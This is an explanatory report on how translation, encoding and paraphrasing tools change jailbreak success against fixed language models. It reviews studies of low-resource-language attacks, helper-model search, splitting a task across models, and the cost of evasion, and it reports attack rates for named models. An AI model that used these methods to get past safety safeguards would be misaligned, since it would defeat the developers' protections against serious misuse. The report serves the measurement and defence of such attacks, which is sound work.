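# How outside translation, speech, image and rewriting tools change the safety of a fixed AI model

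## Why a model's safety can depend on tools its developer does not control

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue and answer text. Before releasing one, a developer usually measures how easily people can get it to help with serious crimes, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. The result applies to the model together with the software available at the time. The model may then stay in service for months with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Meanwhile, anyone can use translators, speech synthesisers, text-recognition programs and paraphrasers to process what they send to the model or receive from it, and these tools keep improving.

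A transformation tool is software that works outside a model and changes the form of a request or an answer. The target model is the model that receives the request, and it is fixed if its weights and safeguards stay the same over some period. Does a fixed model become easier to misuse as these tools improve?

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early reason to think that outside software can affect a model's safety. The researchers paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weak one that mostly did not, and divided the work between them. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working code with a deliberate security hole in 43% of cases, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. The strong model's safeguards did not fail, because it received only the harmless part of the work. Jones and colleagues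 concluded that developers should keep testing a model for as long as it is deployed, because "any new model release could unlock new risks". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, makes the more general point that the assumptions in a risk estimate can stop being true after they are written down.

### What stands between a request and a harmful answer

A model's main training on text does not by itself teach it to refuse requests, so developers add refusal training afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a bomb recipe, the model learns to refuse. Developers strengthen this training by constructing attacks themselves and training the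 model to handle them. But they need specific examples of failure to train against, so they are always somewhat behind people who find new ones.

Classifiers, the second layer, are separate programs, often smaller models. An input classifier checks the request, an output classifier checks the answer, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this kind cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusal training, classifiers and measures such as account bans make up a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have stopped, and it can be as simple as a plain translation of the request.

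### How researchers count success

The standard measure is the attack success rate. Researchers take a set of harmful requests, send each to the model in whatever form they are testing, and have a judge (a person or another program) mark the answers. For *n* requests with up to *K* attempts each,

attack success rate = (number of requests with at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts) ÷ *n*.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate, despite its name, is the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. Changing the set of requests, the judge or *K* can alter the figure a lot.

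Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A model does nothing wrong by answering those last two, but answering them still worsens its score.

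The judge matters even more for tools that change a request's form. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with 50 harmful requests in four low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. A judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%. A stricter one, which checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, put it at 2.7%. The rates differed so much because one of the models had simply translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 final answers. Nobody has validated the stricter judge in this setting either, but it is clearly more accurate here.

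Judges also make mistakes at different rates on different material. If a model truly gives way on a share α of requests, the expected score is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two models both comply with harmful requests half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge makes a different mix of errors on each model, so the measured compliance rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. A new tool that changes the style of a single model's answers could likewise change that model's measured rate without changing how harmful the answers are.

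Repeated attempts also make a harmful answer more likely. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1%, the chance after ninety attempts is about 60%. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unaltered requests to the older model Llama 2 a hundred times each, half of the requests got at least one answer that their stricter judge rated harmful, compared with none on a single try. A comparison of two tools is therefore of little use unless both got the same number of tries.

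A low attack success rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything in an odd format looks very safe. Careful studies therefore report the benign refusal rate too, which is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised the characters of both harmful and harmless requests. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of each when they were disguised, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

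The relevant measure of real-world damage is uplift, which is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it. None of these rates measures that difference. An answer that anyone could find in a library adds nothing to uplift.

### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the explanation that most later work builds on for why changing the form of a request can get it past safeguards. It identifies two causes. The first is that a model's aims can conflict, because its training to follow instructions pulls against its training to refuse. The second, called mismatched generalisation, matters more for transformation tools. A model's main training covers a far larger and more varied body of text than its safety training does, so the model learns to read formats in which it was never taught to refuse. It therefore answers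 requests in those formats instead of refusing them.

Wei and colleagues' clearest evidence came from sending 32 harmful requests, written in a standard text encoding, to two generations of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, so 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read them, refused about two thirds and gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a format cannot flag anything written in it. Later that year, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used an ordinary online translator to show the same gap between what a model can read and what its safeguards cover in human languages.

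Some developers have closed much of the gap since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* says that many leading models now resist most of the well-known methods, though new ones keep appearing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four flagship models in July 2026 against combinations of 67 techniques, including encodings, translation and text rendered as images. The tests looked for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as those that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but 63 in a thousand random combinations for Grok 4.5 and 18 in a thousand for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mismatched generalisation is still a problem for some models and a much smaller one for others, so what a better tool can do depends heavily on the model it is used with.

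### The chain a transformed request must survive

A request that goes through a tool has four places to fail. The tool has to keep the meaning (call this fidelity). The model has to understand what arrives (comprehension). The safeguards have to let it through (passage). And the person has to be able to turn the answer back into something usable (recovery). The chance that a single attempt works is the product:

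success = fidelity × comprehension × passage × recovery.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the arithmetic works. It involves a mediocre translator and a model that reads the language well but refuses four times in five.

| | Mediocre tool | Better tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Comprehension | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Passage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
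| Recovery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Success per attempt | 6.5% | 14.6% | 18% |

The better translator more than doubles the success rate, even though the model is unchanged. However good the translator gets, the success rate cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, because comprehension and passage depend on the model and its safeguards. A developer can estimate those two figures and multiply them to find the highest success rate that better translation alone could produce.

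Outside tools cannot always recover the full quality of an answer, because some of the loss happens inside the model before any tool touches it. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gave this loss its name and found that it varies a great deal by method, with the best methods causing little or none. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic saw a model's score fall from 74% to as low as 32% under some disguises. No translator can put back knowledge that the answer never contained, so in such cases even 18% is too high. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covered 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models, and found that the loss got smaller as the models got more capable. With the strongest, Opus 4.6, it nearly vanished for almost all the attacks, although reasoning-heavy tasks still tended to suffer. For a strong model, the ceiling is therefore close to the passage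 figure alone.

The four factors are not independent either. Multiplying them is exact only if each one is the chance of clearing that step given that the request cleared the earlier steps, and changing the tool can change several of them at once. A cleaner translation is easier for the model to read, but also easier for the safeguards to recognise as harmful. If the better translator in the invented example also cut the chance of passage from 0.2 to 0.08, the success rate would be 5.8%, lower than with the mediocre tool. The two tools would do equally well at a passage chance of about 0.09. So only an experiment can show whether a better tool helps an attacker in a given case.

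### Carrying meaning and searching for wording

The ceiling applies to tools that only convert a request from one form to another, such as a translator, a speech synthesiser or an encoder. These tools have no information about what the safeguards will accept. Other tools search for a wording that the safeguards will accept, which raises passage itself. The typical one is a helper model, a second language model that rewrites a request, reads the target's reply and tries again. If such a search lifted passage from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example, with fidelity and recovery still at only 0.6, success would reach 19.4%, more than a perfect translator could achieve.

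Timm and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in their testing rules. They call a method dynamic if it queries the target repeatedly and adapts to the replies. A rewrite by a language model that never sees the target's reply counts as static. The same paraphrasing program can therefore be static or dynamic, depending on how somebody uses it. Even a translator becomes part of a crude search when a person tries several languages and keeps whichever answer isn't blocked.

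Their results for Grok 4.5 show how much the success rate of attacks can change while the model stays the same. Random combinations of known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries, while combinations of the same techniques chosen by human experts produced 385 in 500. Helper models are taking over this kind of work. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that success against a given target rises with the capability gap, which is the helper's score on a general benchmark minus the target's.

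### Four reasons a success rate can rise

If the attack success rate against a chatbot is higher in June than it was in January, better tools are one possible cause. They can raise the rate through fidelity and recovery, or through passage if they search.

Cheaper tools can also make a fixed model less safe. If a translator costs a tenth as much but is no more accurate, each attempt has the same chance of success, but the same money buys ten attempts instead of one. In the invented example, ten independent attempts with the mediocre translator succeed at least once 49% of the time, compared with 18% for one attempt with a perfect translator. (Repetition helps much less if the safeguards block a given request every time.) The cheaper translator lowers the evasion cost, which is the time or money a person must spend to get past safeguards for a given number of requests. Timm and colleagues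 put the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Attack success can also jump suddenly when somebody publishes a new method, even if the quality and price of the tools haven't changed. It may then fall again, because developers patch attacks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore adapted published techniques instead of copying them word for word, because the exact text of an attack stops working sooner than the idea behind it.

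Finally, a chatbot may no longer run the same model, because companies alter hosted models after release. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), they do not always issue a changelog. Wei and colleagues limited this problem by collecting their data for each model within six days. An update can make a model safer by some measures and less safe by others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event, since a defence that worked at launch may work less well afterwards.

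To isolate the effect of better tools, an experimenter has to replace the old tool with the new one while keeping the model's weights, safeguards, requests, method, judge and number of attempts the same. This is fairly simple with a model whose weights anyone can download. With a hosted chatbot, the company has to keep a dated version available and leave that version, including its classifiers, unchanged.

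## Machine translation and GPT-4: the 2023 finding and its 2026 retest

In the best-known test of a translator against a fixed model, Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023. They took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English test set, translated them with Google Translate, sent the translations to GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. They used one dated version of the model, gpt-4-0613, and set it to always choose the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness from its answers.

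The 2023 study used twelve languages, grouped into three by how much text and data exist in each language, with the untranslated English requests as a baseline. Human annotators counted an answer as a success for the attacker if GPT-4 engaged with the request, and as a refusal if it declined. They marked nonsense, and replies that neither helped nor refused, as unclear.

| Language | Resource group | Success | Refusal | Unclear |
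|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (untranslated) | – | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | Mid | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | Mid | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | Mid | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | Mid | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
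| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | High | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Mandarin | High | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | High | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-4 refused fewer than one Hmong request in twenty, yet the attack worked less often than in Zulu because two thirds of the answers were unclear. Often the model only named the language or translated the request into English. Sometimes it misread a low-resource request, for instance by taking the "script" in a request for a hacking script to be a play. Excluding unclear answers, 86% of the Hmong answers were harmful, compared with 76% for Zulu. So the safeguards barely worked in Hmong, and the loss of meaning limited the attack. Yong and colleagues did not determine whether Google Translate or GPT-4 lost the meaning, which matters a good deal for how much a better translator could add.

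Yong and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 engaged with the request, whether or not the answer would have helped a criminal. A role-play jailbreak in English, popular online at the time, succeeded on 55.8% of the same requests, about as often as translating them into Zulu without a jailbreak. But the English answers were more detailed and used more expert vocabulary, and Yong and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-4 writes better in English. Two attacks with nearly the same success rate may therefore differ in how much they would help a criminal.

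Translation had the advantage that nobody had blocked it yet. The text encoding that had worked on about a third of Wei and colleagues' requests earlier in 2023 worked on only 0.2% of Yong and colleagues' requests, possibly because OpenAI had since added protection against it. Translation was also cheap. Google charged two cents per thousand characters, so translating a 100-character request cost a fifth of a cent.

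### Where the 79% comes from

The figure usually quoted from this experiment, 79%, is the share of requests for which at least one of the four low-resource languages produced a harmful answer. It is higher than the rate for any single language because the imagined attacker tries all four and keeps whichever answer is useful.

Extra tries account for much of that number. The average success rate across the four languages is only 35%. If success in one language had no bearing on success in another, the chance that at least one works would be

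1 − (1 − 0.531)(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.289)(1 − 0.160) ≈ 84%.

The observed 79% is a little lower, presumably because the model tends to refuse some requests in any language. Adding a language can only raise the combined figure. Google's service already covered 77 low-resource languages, so a study that tried eight of them would probably have reported a higher figure for the same model and translator.

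Comparing 79% with the 1% for English is misleading because the 79% allows four tries and English got one. With one try each, the rates are 53% for Zulu and 1% for English. With four tries each, they are 79% for the low-resource group, 22% for the mid-resource group and 11% for the high-resource group. The gap is large either way, so the finding doesn't depend on the extra tries, although its most quoted number, 79%, does. That number is still a fair description of a patient attacker, who can try four languages.

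### MultiJail: the same model with human translators

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested the same version of GPT-4 at about the same time. They first ran a pilot on ChatGPT, using Google Translate to translate 15 harmful requests into 30 languages. About 11% of answers were unsafe in the languages most common on the web, compared with 55% in the least common.

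In the main study, native speakers rather than a machine translated 315 English requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. The resulting benchmark, MultiJail, avoids most of the errors that machine translation would introduce into the requests. Google Translate converted the answers into English, and GPT-4 itself then judged them. In the pilot, GPT-4's judgments had agreed closely with those of human annotators.

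GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages, 4.1% in medium-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource languages. These gaps are much smaller than the ones Yong and colleagues found, probably in large part because the two studies used different languages. MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Yong and colleagues put Bengali in their middle group, and their low-resource languages were Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

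GPT-4 failed on 13.3% of machine-translated Bengali requests in one study and 12.7% of human-translated ones in the other. It is hard to attribute the weakness to garbled input, because GPT-4 was also less safe in Bengali when a native speaker had written the request. However, the studies used different requests and judges, so the similar rates don't prove that translation quality made no difference.

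Deng and colleagues then added a known English jailbreak prompt to every request. Unsafe answers rose to 28.3% in English and to an average of 40.7% in the other nine languages. An attacker who could pick the best of the nine languages for each request would succeed on 79.05% of requests, up from 27.3% without the jailbreak prompt. The language of the request mattered much less with the prompt, perhaps because the prompt itself caused most of the unsafe answers. The 79.05% figure nearly matches the 79.04% that Yong and colleagues reported, but this is a coincidence, because Yong and colleagues tested four low-resource languages without a jailbreak prompt, while Deng and colleagues tested nine languages of all kinds with one.

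The same paper describes a fairly easy remedy. Deng and colleagues had a language model write safety examples in several languages and trained ChatGPT on them. The share of unsafe answers fell by about 6 percentage points on plain requests and 21 points on requests with the jailbreak prompt, though the model became somewhat less useful. By the end of 2023, developers had a way to narrow the gap.

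### The retest

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) checked whether the gap had narrowed. Their paper, *ROK-FORTRESS*, from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, is mainly about national-security requests in English and Korean, but in an appendix they rerun MultiJail on thirteen newer models. Across 81,900 pairs of prompts and responses in ten languages, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% of the time in high-resource ones. The researchers report a p-value of 0.24 for this 2.3-percentage-point difference, which means that if the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

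The p-value is hard to reconcile with the size of the test, which has about 57,000 answers across the two groups of languages. If every answer counted as a separate observation, a difference of 2.3 points would be more than six standard errors from zero, and chance would almost never produce it. The answers are not independent, since all the models faced the same 315 requests, so the right calculation would use fewer than 57,000 observations. Lee and colleagues do not say what they counted as an observation, so their p-value is weak evidence that the gap is gone.

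The results for individual models are more informative. The table gives each model's unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus its rate in high-resource ones.

| Model | Gap (percentage points) | Weights open to download |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 | Yes |
| o4-mini | −0.5 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | No |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 | Yes |
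| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 | Yes |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 | Yes |

Three models account for all of the average gap. The mean for the other ten is about −0.2 points, effectively zero. Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within one point, but they list Gemini 3 Pro at +2.8. They also say all thirteen models were released in 2025 or 2026, although Gemma 2, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024. Two of these 2024 models have the widest gaps in the table.

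The retest has 81,900 responses, exactly twice the 40,950 that thirteen models would give if each answered MultiJail's 3,150 prompts once. Lee and colleagues may have run every prompt both with and without the jailbreak prompt, as Deng and colleagues had done, but this is not clear from the appendix. If they did, that would help explain why the unsafe rates are so much higher than GPT-4's were in 2023. It would also make the gap look smaller than it is for plain requests, because a jailbreak prompt blurred the differences between languages in the original study.

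### Korean requests with and without a jailbreak

The main part of the paper gives a second reason to doubt that the gap has closed everywhere. Lee and colleagues reduced each of their 1,235 national-security requests to one or two plain sentences and sent them to fourteen models in English and Korean. The five closed models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied an average of 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English. Five open-weight models complied 6.0 points more often in Korean. Four of those five (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Qwen 3) had shown no weakness in low-resource languages on MultiJail.

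The mismatch has several possible explanations. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained against it or something similar. The retest also compared low-resource languages with a group that included English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, so a model that is weaker in every language except English could show no gap.

When the researchers used full-length requests with jailbreak tactics built in, translation mostly made the attacks less effective. On a scale from 0 to 100 that weights answers by how dangerous they are, the average score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because people had refined the wording of those attacks on American models, and translation tends to lose careful wording. Some of the apparent safety was also a general reluctance to answer, because certain models refused harmless requests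 in Korean up to about twice as often as in English.

Mistral Large 3 had the biggest drop on these requests, 28 points, while on MultiJail it was 8.8 points less safe in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. So the size of a model's language gap depends on the requests used to measure it. A translator can help an attacker who starts from a plain request but hinder one who starts from a polished jailbreak.

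### Newer models, and old ones still in use

The retest did not include Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, the four languages behind the 79%. Swahili and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers, and a developer is more likely to have safety data in them than in Guarani. The retest doesn't show whether the newest models do far better than GPT-4 did in all four languages, though that is a reasonable guess.

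Companies have also replaced the flagship models in the retest since then, and public figures by language are harder to find for the newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has headings for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and images in its chapters on model safety and robustness, but none for languages, so any results by language would have to be part of those broader tests. Timm and colleagues got good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging because their tests included translation, but the results don't include a rate for any language.

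Most of the progress since 2023 has come from replacing models. The retest ran the old requests on new models, so its good results apply to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, not to gpt-4-0613, whose weights have not changed since Yong and colleagues tested it. A company can withdraw an old hosted model or put a classifier trained on translated requests in front of it, but it can do neither for a downloaded copy. Anyone still running Llama 3.1 8B has a model with a gap of 17.4 points, however well its successors do.

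## What better translation does to a model that stays the same

Anyone who still runs an old model can pair it with the latest translation software. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested how much the translator matters and concluded that translation quality is "the critical factor" in whether a jailbreak works in a low-resource language. If that is right, every improvement in translation software makes fixed models easier to misuse, but their results fit other explanations at least as well.

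### Four languages and seven models

Marx and Dunaiski chose Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Each makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web text that many developers train on. The English material came from MultiJail and from a collection of 537 conversations in which people had persuaded a model to give harmful help over several messages. The researchers translated it into the four languages with Google Translate and kept only what translated best, 47 single requests and 55 conversations. They sent these to seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. All seven are far behind today's flagship models.

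Translation alone rarely drew harmful answers to single messages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language (17.4% in isiZulu, 13.0% in Kiswahili). Translation into Kiswahili was already a weak attack in 2023, when Deng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 7.94% of plain Kiswahili requests. Marx and Dunaiski present the newer rates as a steep fall because they compare them with 83.49%, the rate Deng and colleagues found when they added a jailbreak prompt to the Kiswahili requests.

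Conversations gave very different results. The automated rates in the table pool all seven models, for a total of 385 conversations per language. In a second round, human testers fluent in each language held the conversations themselves.

| Language | Round-trip BLEU | Success, automated | Success, human testers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
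| Kiswahili | 0.52 | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 0.50 | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 0.48 | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

The automated attack worked more often in languages that Google Translate translated better. Marx and Dunaiski report a correlation of 0.92 between the success rate and BLEU, a common score for translation quality.

### What BLEU counts

BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference text. For each length *n* from one to four words, *p*ₙ is the share of the translation's *n*-word runs that also occur in the reference. Then

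BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

where *B* is a penalty that drops below 1 if the translation is shorter than the reference. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose the reference is "The clinic opens at nine on Monday" and the translation has "noon" instead of "nine". The translation matches the reference on six of seven words, four of six two-word sequences, two of five three-word sequences and one of four four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 0.49. A translation with "9" instead of "nine" also scores 0.49, although it means the same as the reference.

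Marx and Dunaiski had no reference translations, so they translated each prompt back into English and compared the result with the original. This method also picks up errors made in translating back. It can miss errors that cancel out, for instance when the software translates an idiom word for word into nonsense and then translates the nonsense back into the idiom.

BLEU agrees only loosely with human judgment. *Omnilingual MT*, a paper from Meta (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026), compared automatic scores with human ratings for 144 translation directions. BLEU's rank correlation with the ratings averaged 0.32, and the best score tested reached 0.52. In one example, the software translated the Swedish word for "cucumber" as "tomato", and the automatic scores penalized this error less than the human rating scale does. This is a serious weakness here because a single wrong noun can make a dangerous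 request pointless.

The table's BLEU averages cover all the conversation prompts, including those that Marx and Dunaiski threw out. A prompt needed a score of about 0.60 in isiXhosa and 0.79 in Afrikaans to be sent. The correlation therefore links the translation quality of the full set to the success of a smaller, better-translated set.

### Four points and several explanations

The four BLEU averages and four success rates in the table have a correlation of about 0.87, a little below the reported 0.92. Neither figure is strong evidence of a relationship. With only four points and no real relationship, all correlations between −1 and 1 are about equally likely, so one of at least 0.87 in either direction would occur 13% of the time, and one of at least 0.92 would occur 8% of the time.

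A bigger problem is that the models' own command of the four languages probably follows the same order. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) measured how well Llama 3.1 8B translates from English into African languages. It used chrF++, which compares runs of characters as well as words and so suits languages like isiZulu that pack a lot of grammar into one long word. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 62 in Afrikaans, 38 in Kiswahili and 12 in both isiZulu and isiXhosa. These scores correlate with Marx and Dunaiski's success rates at 0.98, better than Google Translate's BLEU scores do. Each language's share of Common Crawl correlates with them at 0.96.

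Llama 3.1 8B was not among the seven models, and we cannot tell from four data points which explanation is right. But a model that can barely write isiXhosa will give poor answers in it however good the incoming translation is. Marx and Dunaiski found more garbled and irrelevant answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu and took this as a sign of bad translation, but a model with a weak grasp of these languages would be just as likely to give such answers.

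Their other argument rests on the human testers, who raised the success rate in every language. Each language had three testers except Kiswahili, which had one, who held ten conversations with each of three models. The testers for the African languages corrected the machine-translated opening message and then continued for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies. The automated system had sent fixed messages regardless of the replies, so the human round changed the attacker's strategy as well as the translation.

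English needed no translation, yet its success rate rose by 15.3 points, which shows how much the strategy could matter. Only Afrikaans gained more. The gains for isiXhosa and isiZulu were about three points smaller than for English, so the strategy alone could account for them. In relative terms, though, success rates rose slightly more in isiXhosa (27%) and isiZulu (26%) than in English (21%). Afrikaans would not be expected to gain the most if translation quality were the critical factor, because Google Translate's Afrikaans needed the least correction by a native speaker.

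Individual skill also made a large difference. One isiZulu tester succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%, while for isiXhosa the range was 37% to 74%. The testers worked with only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, but the automated rates also include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model, and GPT-4o mini, one of the least resistant. Including these two models could have raised or lowered the automated rates relative to the testers' rates.

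Poor translation very likely still explains some of the failures in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but the study can't show how many.

### What a clean experiment would look like

A clean test would change only the translator. An experimenter could take a model with downloadable weights and give it three versions of the same isiXhosa conversations, produced by a 2022 machine translator, a 2026 machine translator and a professional. Native speakers would judge the answers without knowing which translator had produced the request. Harmless questions, translated in the same three ways, would show how much the model understood.

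The experimenter should also vary the translation of the request and of the answer separately, since a better tool might help much more with one than the other. Repeating the test on models that differ in their isiXhosa ability would separate the translator's contribution from the model's. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 51%, the experimenter would need about 1,560 independent conversations per translator, or somewhat fewer if the same conversations are run with every translator.

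Deng and colleagues came fairly close to testing the effect of better translation on a fixed model in 2023. They replaced the native speakers' translations in MultiJail with Google Translate's and sent both versions to the same ChatGPT model. The unsafe rate was 10.19% with human translation and 11.15% with machine translation, a difference of 27 answers in 2,835 that chance could easily produce. For short, plain requests in MultiJail's nine languages, using a native speaker instead of Google Translate did not help an attacker.

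Longer, more elaborate attacks may depend more on the translator. When Deng and colleagues also translated the English jailbreak prompt into each target language, ChatGPT's unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the biggest drop in low-resource languages. They think the model did not fully understand the translated prompt, though flaws in the translation could have had the same effect. Either way, a long prompt contains more that can be mistranslated or misunderstood than a one-line request does. This fits Marx and Dunaiski's data, where language mattered in conversations but hardly at all in single messages.

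### When a worse translation gets more answers

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Minionese* that damaging a translation sometimes made an attack more likely to succeed, so clearer requests don't always work better. They tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, each with a harmless twin of similar wording. In one condition, they ran the text back and forth through Google Translate so that it drifted from the original.

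Aya failed to refuse 14% of Korean requests with a single clean translation and 51% with repeated translation. For Hindi requests to Llama, the rate rose from 15% to 48%. The effect was largest in languages with a moderate amount of training text. Averaged over everything, the two kinds of translation gave fairly similar results.

To find out why the models often complied with harmful requests in some languages, Ifebi and colleagues examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model reads a request. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations alone. In all but the lowest-resource languages, the probe scored a random harmful request as more likely to be harmful than a random harmless one at least 85% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about whether a request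 was harmful, even in languages where the models often complied.

Refusal seems to depend on a more specific signal. Take the average activations for English requests that the model refused, subtract the average for those it answered, and scale the result to length one. This gives a refusal direction, *r*. In Ifebi and colleagues' account, the model refuses a request with activations *h* when

*r* · *h* > *τ*,

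where *τ* is a threshold. Activations can carry plenty of information about harm and still fall short of *τ*, because only the part that lies along *r* counts. The pattern that marks harm in high-resource languages was already 40 to 65 degrees away from the English one, and in the lowest-resource languages it was 85 to 90 degrees away. As a rough guide, a signal at 50 degrees to the direction that matters keeps 64% of its strength along it, and a signal at 87 degrees keeps only 5%.

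For Yoruba and Zulu, the probe did little better than chance in the later layers. This suggests a more basic failure, in which those layers no longer represented the requests as harmful.

This plausibly explains mismatched generalisation in terms of a model's internals, but the evidence is still correlational because nobody tested whether strengthening the missing signal restores refusals. Across languages, stronger harm signals went with weaker refusal signals in Llama and Aya, but with stronger refusal signals in Qwen. The main probe results also come from text translated only once, so applying the explanation to repeatedly translated text is an extrapolation.

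Another possible explanation for the Korean and Hindi results is that repeated translation changed some requests so much that they were no longer harmful, and the model was right to answer them. Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, whether or not it helped with the original request. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 97% of Zulu requests by that measure, but many of its answers must have been useless, since its chrF++ score of 12 suggests it can hardly write Zulu. The scoring method also mattered when Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks. Low-resource translation ranked first under two lenient judges and last under the strictest.

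### Which way a better translation pushes

A better translation helps an attack by making the request clearer to the model, but it also makes the request easier for the model's safeguards to catch. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how the model responds to a harmful request it understands perfectly.

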